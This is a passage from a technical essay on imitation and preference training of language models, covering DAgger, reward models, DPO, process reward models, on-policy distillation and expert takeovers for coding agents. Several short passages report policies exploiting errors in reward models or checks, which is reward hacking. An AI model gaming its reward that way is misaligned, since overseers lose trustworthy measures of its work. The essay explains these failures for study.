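| Second | 41,914 | Better models trained on demonstrations, and the best of 8 samples according to the first reward model |
| Third | 47,145 | A policy trained against the first reward model, and the best of 8 or 63 samples according to the second |
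| Fourth | 64,709 | Policies trained against the third reward model, and the best of 8 to 512 samples according to it |

This is DAgger's loop with a reward model in place of the policy. About 86% of the 17,564 comparisons added for the fourth reward model included at least one summary optimised against the third model, and these summaries were the most likely to expose the third model's errors.

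An earlier project had collected labels continuously during training, and its labellers rewarded summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected labels in large batches, so that they had time to check the labels and give contractors feedback. They also kept including comparisons between human summaries and those of a fixed model, so that they would notice if the contractors' standards drifted.

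They also cleaned the data and improved the training settings between generations, so their records do not show how much the fresh comparisons helped. They had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on answers from models trained only on demonstrations, and some on answers from policies already trained on preferences.

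### Training directly on the pairs

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is complicated, because the policy has to write new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that removes both the separate reward model and the new answers. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

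The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. It cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

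The developer can minimise this loss by ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of answer pairs. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities before training.

Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so any opening that the two answers share cancels out. If two pencil solutions share their first 59 tokens and then diverge, one with 408 and the other with 398, the first remaining term compares those two tokens in the same state. The pair then works much like a DAgger label, with the added information that 398 is wrong. Two solutions sampled separately usually diverge within a few words, and DPO then lowers the relative probability of everything after that point in the rejected solution, including the correct steps.

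Over-optimisation occurs even without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of models trained with DPO and similar methods also rises then falls as they move away from their starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits this pattern well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well.

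### New answers, old judgements

DPO's fixed pairs come from an earlier policy, so the states in them become outdated as the policy changes, as with any recorded data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested how much this matters by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. In the *offline* version, they trained a model with DPO on existing human comparisons. In the *online* version, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, sampled 25 new summaries per post from the policy, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

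The online version won 10 to 12 percentage points more often, with GPT-4o as the judge. The two versions used the same training method, starting model and number of training steps, and differed only in the pairs they were trained on.

This is puzzling because the online version received no new human judgements. The reward model labelled the new summaries using only what it had learned from the old comparisons, so the new pairs contain no information about human preferences that wasn't already available to the offline version. Swamy and colleagues also proved that the two versions reach the same policy under ideal conditions, which include exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules as the policy.

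Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, so online training's advantage over offline training can't come entirely from new pairs making the training problem easier to solve. Reward models may benefit from human comparisons that cover a wide variety of summaries, but this doesn't fully explain the advantage either, because online training still improved on the offline result when every summary came from one model.

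Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to learn a rule for recognising quality, and simpler rules take fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning, or online DPO, then searches for a policy that does well by that rule. Offline DPO has to use the same comparisons to learn how to write, which is more complicated.

In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the online advantage would vanish wherever judging is no easier than writing, and tested this twice. When summaries were only two words long, the advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when they changed the standard of quality to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with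 a particular human summary. A model has to know the human summary to judge by that standard, and a model that knows it can write it out.

The first test also fits the explanation that online training helps by exposing the policy to its own mistakes, since an early mistake in a two-word summary can affect almost no later words. Swamy and colleagues doubt this explanation because a language model can't take back a token. A model that can write "wait" can repair some mistakes, although a short summary gives it little opportunity. The ROUGE-L test is stronger evidence for their account because it removed online training's advantage by changing the standard of quality, without changing the length. Both tests concern summarisation with fairly small models.

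These experiments compare two ways of using the same judgements, so they do not directly show that an hour of judging is worth more than an hour of writing demonstrations. They do suggest why it could be, since demonstrations, like offline DPO, require the model to learn to write directly from the labels. The advantage should be largest for answers that are long and difficult to write but easy to check, which may include proofs if the judge can follow each step.

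### Marking each step

A judge can give more detailed feedback by marking every step of one solution instead of choosing between two solutions. This is the closest form of human judgement to DAgger, because the judge assesses the learner's actions in states the learner reached. Unlike a DAgger expert, the judge doesn't have to write the correct step.

The best-known collection of such marks, PRM800K, contains roughly 800,000 step labels. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), human experts marked each reasoning step, which produced high-quality labels but was slow, expensive and hard to scale. A model trained on such marks, called a *process reward model*, scores each step, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the result.

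*AutoPRM* (2024) used a quicker procedure. Annotators read the problem, a standard solution and the model's attempt, then identified the first step with a significant error. They counted a step as a significant error if its reasoning was wrong, or if it made the right answer unreachable unless the model revised it. All earlier steps were labelled "correct" and all later ones "incorrect". A ten-step solution has 11 possible verdicts, including one for no error, so each verdict carries at most about 3.5 bits of information.

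The rule has a drawback for teaching recovery. If the model writes 398 and then "wait, 17 × 24 is 408", the correction comes after the first error, so it is also labelled "incorrect". A reward model trained on these labels can learn that good solutions don't contain mistakes, but not that correcting a mistake is better than continuing with it.

According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman and colleagues were the first to show that checking individual steps with a process reward model improves mathematical reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise reports that reward models have been more reliable when trained on step labels than on outcomes alone. Human labels for individual steps are therefore useful, but few developers can afford many of them.

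Later projects computed the marks automatically. A model writes many completions from each step, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. This score is close to the cost-to-go that an expert supplies in AggreVaTe, except that a model finishes each episode, as in the original SEARN. Scoring a ten-step solution with sixteen completions per step takes 160 completions, but the only human input is the correct final answer.

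These scores can reward a retraction, because writing "wait" after 398 makes the right answer more likely. But they have other faults. If the model nearly always corrects 398 later, the false step will score well. A correct step in an unfamiliar method will score poorly if the model can't finish the solution from there.

Process reward models face the same distribution shift as other reward models. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy optimised directly against their scores can exploit their errors without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than the common school and competition sets, and did worse on them than general language models asked to criticise each step.

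### Programs and models as judges

Developers now use programs and other models for many judgments that people once made. The simplest replacement is a program that checks whether the model's final answer to the pencil problem is 50. The result is a *verifiable reward*, which a developer can use for reinforcement learning without a reward model. The check's accuracy doesn't depend on which answers people compared in the past, so developers don't have to collect new labels as the policy changes.

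Reinforcement learning on successful attempts may also be why the Qwen3 thinking models withstood planted errors in the tests by Sinha and colleagues. But the method requires a known answer, and it can still be exploited, although *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* claims that it removes the opportunities for exploitation that learned reward models leave. A program that checks only the final number will still reward a solution that reaches 50 through the incorrect step "398 − 158 = 250".

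The same paper proposes automatic checks for individual steps. Each operation in a solution has declared input and output types, and a program checks that the step matches them, without human marking. But a check that only confirms that a product is a whole number would accept 398 as well as 408.

Open-ended text has no final answer to check, and simple automatic scores are a poor substitute. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, a family of scores for word overlap with a human summary. ROUGE matched people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained on demonstrations, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from their preference-trained model. Their reward model still matched people's choices 62% of the time on the latter. A fixed formula can therefore become less useful as the policy improves.

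A *rubric* is a set of written criteria that a person or a model can use to judge one answer at a time. Stiennon and colleagues had contractors score summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each on a seven-point scale with a written rubric. A summary with any detail that wasn't in the original post could score at most 5 for accuracy. Summaries from their larger preference-trained model received full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for those from the model trained on demonstrations. Grove MoE's developers had a language model do the grading. *PRO-Step* trains a model to judge each step of a research task by whether the reasoning is valid and whether the retrieved documents support it.

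Model judges can also make the comparisons. In the test with summaries from a single source, Swamy and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better summary in each pair, and online training on those choices improved the policy. But GPT-4o also judged the final result, so the test shows that the policy came to match GPT-4o's preferences. If GPT-4o shares the reward models' bias towards long summaries, for example, both training and evaluation would reward length.

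## Stronger models as experts: on-policy distillation

When GPT-4o judged pairs of summaries, it gave one verdict per pair. A model can also give a DAgger label for every prefix of the learner's text. In *on-policy distillation*, a *teacher* model, usually larger or more thoroughly trained than the *student*, labels the student's text in this way.

### One reading labels every prefix

When a language model reads a text, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position. The teacher can therefore read the student's 400-token pencil solution in one *forward pass* through the network and give its probabilities after all 400 prefixes, including those that contain the number 398, without generating any text.

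This removes three of the five objections to human labels. The number of states hardly matters any more. Thinking Machines estimated the teacher's computation in its run at $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, counted as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, that is enough to process about 1.3 billion tokens. A person spending five seconds on each token would need 1.8 million hours. The number of teachers also has little effect on training time. When *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced one teacher with three frozen models, a training step took 1,043 seconds instead of 868, because generating the student's text takes up most of each step.

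The labels also carry more information than the single token a person can name, and they stay current because the teacher labels the student's new answers at every step of training.

Two objections to using a stronger model as the teacher remain. Nobody has written a rule for what the teacher should do after a mistake, so its behavior there depends on whatever training it had. The teacher also has to be better than the student in the states the student reaches, which is a stricter requirement than solving more problems than the student does.

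### A cost for every token

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $q$ for the teacher and $s$ for a prefix the student wrote. The loss in use, which Arora and colleagues could only estimate with a stand-in expert, is now something a developer can compute and minimise directly. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One choice is the *forward KL*:

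$$\sum_v q(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{q(v \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}$$

In the forward KL, only the term $-\sum_v q(v \mid s)\log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)$ depends on the student. It is the ordinary log-loss, averaged over the labels the teacher might give. If the teacher put all its probability on one token, minimizing this loss would be DAgger's training step, so minimizing the forward KL on the student's prefixes is DAgger with soft labels.

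The *reverse KL* swaps the two models:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{q(v \mid s)}$$

Here the student's probabilities do the weighting. The token $y_t$ that the student has just written is a random draw from those probabilities, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the whole sum:

$$c_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log q(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The teacher then only has to provide one number per token. A reinforcement-learning update uses $-c_t$ as the reward for each token, which makes tokens with a high $c_t$ less likely. This reward has the same form as the KL penalty in preference training, with the teacher in place of the starting model. Thinking Machines notes that developers whose code already has that penalty can switch to distillation by changing one line.

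In the pencil problem, suppose the student hesitates between 398 and 408:

| Token the student writes | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398, after "17 × 24 =" | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.4 |
| 408, after "17 × 24 =" | 0.40 | 0.98 | −0.9 |
| 48, after "240 ÷ 5 =" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The log ratio in the first row is $\log(0.60/0.02) = \log 30 \approx 3.4$. The reverse KL in that state is the average of the log ratios in the first two rows, weighted by the student's probabilities, which is 1.7.

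The last row, the wrong final answer, receives no penalty. Once the prefix has 240 pencils left to share, 48 follows, so the teacher gives it as high a probability as the student does, as with the wrong answer in the ice-cube example. The penalty falls on 398 instead, where it is most useful, because a student that stops writing 398 will also stop writing 48. If the teacher tends to correct mistakes, there will be a second penalty at the next token. For example, if the student continues with a token to which it gives probability 0.9, and the teacher gives that token only 0.3 because it favours "wait", the penalty is 1.1.

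Penalizing each token only for its own disagreement with the teacher is a simplification, because writing 398 also determines which states come later. The exact gradient of the reverse KL between whole answers would penalize it for every later disagreement as well. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simplified version is biased but much less noisy, with a worst-case variance bound that grows with $T^2$ rather than $T^4$. Thinking Machines tried counting later disagreements and saw no improvement. Like DAgger, the simplified method ignores how each choice affects later ones, a flaw AggreVaTe was meant to fix.

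### Committing to one kind of answer

The two KLs lead to different students when the student can't fully copy the teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by method A or method B, each with probability just under 0.5, and writes nonsense with probability 0.001. One student might always use method A, while another splits its probability equally among method A, method B and nonsense.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
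|---|---|---|
| Always method A | infinite | 0.69 |
| A third each | 0.40 | 1.67 |

The forward KL penalizes omissions most, so it is lower for the second student, even though a third of that student's answers are nonsense. The reverse KL is lower for the first student. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) chose the reverse KL for this reason in *MiniLLM*. They argue that a small student trained with the forward KL writes text the teacher would almost never write, while one trained with the reverse KL concentrates on the teacher's main kinds of answer.

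The drawback is that the student gets feedback only on tokens it writes. If it never writes 408, it gets no score for 408. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, points out that a penalty on one token lowers that token's probability without identifying a better one, so the freed probability goes to whatever other tokens the student already favoured. Comparing the teacher's and student's full sets of probabilities at each prefix partly avoids this problem. Developers also usually fine-tune the student on recorded teacher answers first, which can give it new tokens to choose from.

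### From translation to language models

The idea is older than today's chat models. In 2016, Kim and Rush introduced training a student on answers written by the teacher, which became standard in machine translation. In *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) recognised that this method was behaviour cloning and proposed using the teacher as a DAgger expert.

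They first checked that the teacher could usefully continue a translation the student had started. On a German–English task, the student, a small recurrent network, scored 28.6 BLEU, and the teacher, a large Transformer, scored 33.8. When the student began each translation and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4. The teacher recovered about half of the difference even though it could not change what the student had already written.

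Their algorithm differs from DAgger in two ways. First, each batch of training data replaces the last one instead of being added to a growing dataset, so the compute per step stays constant. Second, it mixes whole texts, taking each example either from the recorded data or from the student, whose share grows during training. The teacher therefore never has to generate text, whereas in DAgger's mixture it would generate tokens at random positions. Students trained this way scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on translation and summarisation than students trained without a teacher, and ran up to 14 times faster than the teacher.

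In 2023, Gu and colleagues and a second group, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, applied the approach to large pretrained models. The second group's paper, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, compared several measures of distance. It also tested a teacher and student of the same size on school mathematics. The teacher, fine-tuned on such problems, solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4% before training. Students trained on their own answers outperformed both the teacher and students trained on recorded text.

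### What it costs

The best-known comparison with reinforcement learning comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen developers took one 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on teacher answers, and continued its training in two ways:

| Training | AIME'24, average | AIME'24, at least one of 64 correct | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
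| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | 55.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the compute. The developers also stress that only distillation raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, but AIME'24 has 30 problems, so that rise is a single problem. The table leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

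To reproduce the result, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 teacher answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. The company calculates that reaching 70% by further fine-tuning on recorded answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure assumes the answers already exist, and the higher one includes the compute the teacher would need to write them.

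Thinking Machines estimated that baseline rather than running it. Accuracy in the fine-tuning run had risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extending that trend put 70% at about two million prompts. Fine-tuning might have stalled before then, which would make distillation look even better, or reached 70% sooner with better-chosen data. The saving also covers only the last ten points of accuracy. The baseline's compute is four times that of the first 400,000 prompts, so it counts only the other 1.6 million. If both routes are counted from the base model, the saving falls to a factor of about 3 to 4.

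### Which developers use it

The Qwen developers train their small models with on-policy distillation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that also handle images, describes the same two phases as for Qwen3. The student first trains on recorded teacher answers, then writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them.

According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a review of other developers' reports, DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra all use on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models. The developers train a separate copy of the model for each field, such as mathematics or code, and then one student learns from all of them while writing its own answers. Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten of these teachers. GLM-5 uses an earlier version of itself as the teacher, to recover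 abilities that faded during later stages of training.

Most of these teachers are no bigger than the student. They start as copies of the same base model, and reinforcement learning makes each one better in a single field. Distillation was originally used to compress a large model into a small one. This different use suits models that tend to lose skills from one stage of training during the next. The reports show that developers use the method, but they describe whole pipelines and can't show how much one stage contributed. The review also doesn't cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

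### Prefixes the teacher would never write

Much of the research published in 2026 is about how on-policy distillation fails. The most basic problem is with DAgger's central assumption that the expert knows what to do in the learner's states. A language model knows this only if it learned it in training, and a strong teacher seldom encounters prefixes as bad as a weak student's.

The clearest measurement comes from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*. They had a 4-billion-parameter teacher solve mathematics problems from the beginning and finish attempts that a smaller student had begun. They then trained the teacher further with reinforcement learning, either on whole problems or on finishing the student's attempts. The last two columns show the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student after distillation, up from 22.5%. In the last column, the teacher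 also took over for short stretches while the student was writing.

| Teacher | From the problem alone | From the student's prefixes | Student afterwards | Student afterwards, with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 45.4% |
| Trained on the student's prefixes | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% | 47.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher better at solving problems, but barely better at rescuing the student's attempts, and its student did not improve. Training on the student's prefixes helped with both, but the takeovers, which are corrected continuations, helped more, adding five to six points with every teacher. A takeover began when the teacher's most likely next token signalled reflection, such as "wait", and no such token was among the student's five most likely.

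Long answers make the problem worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher continue. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since such a long answer may already have settled on a conclusion. Even so, the teacher's labels late in an answer come from states where it can do little to improve the result. In training, answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable, starting at the ends of the answers and spreading towards the beginning, so the simplest repair is to train on shorter answers.

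A teacher can also reward bad text. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a loop, repeating itself. With the repetitions in its context, the teacher assigns high probability to more of them, so the student is barely penalised for each repeated token. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the same behaviour was behind self-conditioning, but here it occurs in the teacher.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, deal with such cases by checking the final answers. They discard a correct solution if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does, and an incorrect one if the teacher assigns it a higher probability. For a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems from 40.7% to 45.9%. The filter needs no extra answers from the student, but it works only on problems where the correct answer is known,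 and it doesn't change the teacher's labels in the solutions it keeps.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, found that the teacher becomes more certain of the next token as it continues a student's prefix itself, but not as the student continues it. They therefore also train the student on teacher continuations that start where the two models disagree most. These continuations have to be short because each further token leads away from the states the student would reach. They derive a best length, which falls as the models' disagreement per token grows, and report gains in mathematics and code.

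The result hardest to reconcile with the original argument comes from *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 students only on problems the students failed, where an expert's corrections should help most. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even though the students kept getting closer to their teachers' probabilities. The same pipeline improved accuracy by 4.6 points when failures didn't dominate the training problems. If the configurations were independent, eight declines would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but they share models and methods. The finding suggests that the method gains much of its accuracy by making students more reliable on problems they can already solve, though it doesn't show that labels on mistaken prefixes are always useless.

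### Teachers the student can't follow

Li and colleagues found that the highest-scoring teacher can fail to improve the student at all. Their student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They compared two teachers, R1-Distill-7B and JustRL-1.5B. R1-Distill-7B is a larger model from the same family. JustRL-1.5B is the student itself after reinforcement learning, and it scores slightly lower than R1-Distill-7B. The student closed more than 80% of its gap to JustRL-1.5B but gained nothing from R1-Distill-7B.

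They then used JustRL-1.5B as the student. Distillation from R1-Distill-7B, the higher-scoring model, reduced the student's performance to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Distillation from the weak R1-Distill-1.5B had almost exactly the same effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the two R1-Distill models give nearly identical guidance in the student's states because similar training taught them the same way of reasoning. A perfect copy of the larger model would match its score, but a small student can copy only some of what the larger model does, and here it seems to have copied the way of reasoning without becoming as accurate.

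So the teacher has to offer something new, and it also has to produce text the student can learn from. In a separate comparison, a small base model learned more from a teacher whose likeliest tokens overlapped with its own than from an equally accurate teacher with less overlap. To address low overlap, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of the teacher's recorded answers. Distillation then ran more smoothly and ended at a higher accuracy. The student without this step received less training overall, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than from greater similarity. Still, Qwen's two phases and Thinking Machines' run also begin with behaviour cloning, which here prepares the student for on-policy training instead of replacing it.

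### When one token stands for the whole distribution

The estimate $c_t$ depends on a single token. In the pencil example, it is 3.4 or −0.9 in a state where the true value is 1.7. Fu and colleagues found that most tokens the student writes receive a penalty, so the few that receive a reward, which can be filler, have a large influence.

The student can also be penalised for writing exactly the text the teacher would have written, if the two models split that text into tokens differently. For example, if the student splits the marker that opens its working in different places than the teacher does, the teacher gives the student's first token a very low probability.

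The proposed fix compares the student and teacher on all of the teacher's most likely tokens at each prefix. On five sets of mathematics problems, the student's average rose from 28.2% to 36.4% with the one-token estimate and to 41.7% with the broader comparison. The teacher averaged 56.0%. However, ignoring the mismatched markers brought the one-token method to 40.7%, so mismatched tokens account for most of the difference between the two methods.

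This does not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the one-token estimate was about as good as comparing up to 64 tokens, because their teacher was a further-trained version of the student. The two therefore split text into tokens the same way and began with similar tendencies. Developers who distil between copies of one base model can probably keep the one-token estimate, which takes less compute, but those who combine different model families have more reason to compare more tokens.

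### The same model as teacher

If similarity matters so much, the ideal teacher in this respect is the student itself, with extra information such as a worked solution in its prompt. If $k$ is that information, the cost of a token in this *self-distillation* is

$$c_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, k, y_{<t})$$

If reading a solution to the pencil problem lowers the model's probability for 398 from 0.6 to 0.02, the cost is again 3.4.

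According to Ma and colleagues, researchers have also used demonstrations and feedback from the environment, such as a program's error message, in the same way as a solution. Hugging Face describes a commercial example, Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5. Cursor puts a hint about the desired behaviour into the teacher's context and trains the model to behave the same way without the hint.

This setup can bring back the knowledge mismatch between expert and learner that affects demonstrations. The student can work out 408 itself, but not a chemist's year of birth that only the teacher has read. Zhang therefore says these methods require the student to be able to turn the teacher's extra information into behaviour it can produce alone, and treats this condition as open.

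An earlier version of the model can also be the teacher, as in GLM-5. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat prompts then brought instruction following back to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

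Recorded answers from the old model work less well for this purpose. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, which should have changed nothing, the model got worse at following instructions. The company's explanation is that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates change the model and the recorded answers are no longer on-policy. A fixed teacher corrects this drift by scoring new answers as the model changes.

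### Where the first expert comes from

If a teacher learned from another teacher, we still have to explain where that other teacher's skill came from. In the pipelines that Hugging Face reviews, the chain usually ends in reinforcement learning. Each DeepSeek-V4 specialist trained on demonstrations and then by trial and error against a reward, and distillation passed on what the specialists had learned.

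Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than ten steps, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. The company suggests that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, and that copying one is easy once it exists. Because the search still has to happen first, distilling a specialist into a single copy of its own base model saves no compute. Distillation is worthwhile when there are several specialists to merge or several students to teach.

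Trial and error in turn needs a model that sometimes succeeds and a way to recognise success. The model's ability to succeed at all comes mainly from pretraining on human-written text. The check for success may be a program, a known answer or a reward model trained on human judgements.

Students sometimes outperform their teachers, as those of Agarwal and colleagues did. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that, with its variant of the method, a 0.6-billion-parameter student beat its 8-billion-parameter teacher's score of 64.5% on a set of logic puzzles. Standard on-policy distillation collapsed halfway through the same task and, after recovering, stayed below the teacher. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover such gains, so a developer can't count on them.

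For an essay or a piece of advice, no program can check the answer, and the first expert is a model shaped by demonstrations and preferences. Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's text. This prevents the student from exploiting errors in the score, but it doesn't protect against errors in the teacher. If the teacher writes long answers because its reward model scored them too highly, a student that matches it perfectly will write long answers too.

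## Expert corrections in multi-step agent tasks

A mistake in a single written answer can spoil only the rest of that answer, but a language-model agent also uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reads their results, so its mistakes also change the thing it is working on. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that bills a school for 16 boxes of pencils when the school ordered 17. The fault is in the file that reads orders, but the agent edits the file that prints bills and introduces a second fault. Its later tests give confusing results, which accumulate in its context. A demonstration by an expert who went straight to the right file would not include this situation.

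DAgger fits multi-step agent tasks better than it fits ordinary text. The natural action is a turn, made up of some reasoning and a command, and a software task can take up to 80 turns. A programmer can add little by choosing the next token, but can usually say what to do after a failed test. Mistakes are also often easier to repair. The 398 in the pencil problem stays in the text, whereas an expert can restore an edited file, although the record of the edit remains in the agent's context. Some actions still can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong bill to the school.

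Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far a student agent drifts from the expert whose runs it was trained on. They collected runs on ten programming problems, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the student's vectors with the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, then rose more slowly. The expert's own runs stayed close to one another. This measure can't distinguish a mistake from a different but equally good approach, so it shows that the states differ but not how much harm that does.

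### Letting a stronger model finish the run

To collect an *on-policy expert correction*, Lauffer and colleagues pick a random turn between 0 and 30 and let the student work on a task until that turn. A stronger model, the expert, then takes over and works until the task is finished. The expert sees the student's whole history, rewritten in the expert's format, but isn't told that another model produced the earlier turns. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

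A run enters the training set only if the repaired program passes all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the code's behaviour. The student then trains only on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the context but don't count towards the loss, like the prompt in supervised fine-tuning.

With DAgger, the expert would instead supply one corrected turn at each state. Lauffer and colleagues give two practical objections to this in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. A single corrected turn doesn't produce a finished program to test, and an expert model called separately at every turn may have to process the whole history each time. In their method, as in any where the expert continues the student's run, only the expert's first turn labels a state the student reached by itself. They acknowledge that the method lacks DAgger's guarantee,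 and that the student's part of each run goes out of date as training continues.

Their larger student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 runs by the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
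| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| The same, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The even mixture solved 23 more problems than 2,000 full expert runs did. The last two rows show how easily bad turns can cancel such a gain. Training on the student's own turns removed almost all of the gain, though it made no difference to a student with 7 billion parameters. In the "repetitive" runs, the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Only 45 runs in the 32-billion-parameter experiment were repetitive, and all of them had passed the unit tests.

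These figures come without margins of error. When Lauffer and colleagues tested another group's 32-billion-parameter model, it solved 36.4% of the problems, while that group had published 40.2%. A different test set-up can therefore shift a score by almost as much as the 4.6 points gained from takeovers. The takeover comparison is fairer because it was made within one set-up, and the smaller student's results also favour takeovers.

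The paper's claim that later takeovers teach more has much less support. With training sets of equal size, students solved 31.0% of problems when the takeovers in their training set came at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% when they came at turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% when they came at turns 16 to 30. The highest and lowest results differ by eight problems.

### A teacher label at every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the 2011 algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They apply DAgger's mixture of teacher and student at each turn, and the teacher labels every turn regardless of which model acted. In each of five rounds, they collect 512 runs and discard those that end without a valid submission.

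Another variant, named after AggreVaTe, has the student act for up to 40 turns before the teacher finishes the task. It takes only this order of control from AggreVaTe. The labels are still the teacher's actions, so the student never learns how much an action affects the outcome.

The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model specialised in programming. Li and colleagues tested on 100 tasks held out from the training collection and on 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out the 34 that failed to run on their system.

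| Training | 4B, 100 held-back tasks | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, 100 held-back tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Cloning of successful teacher runs | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
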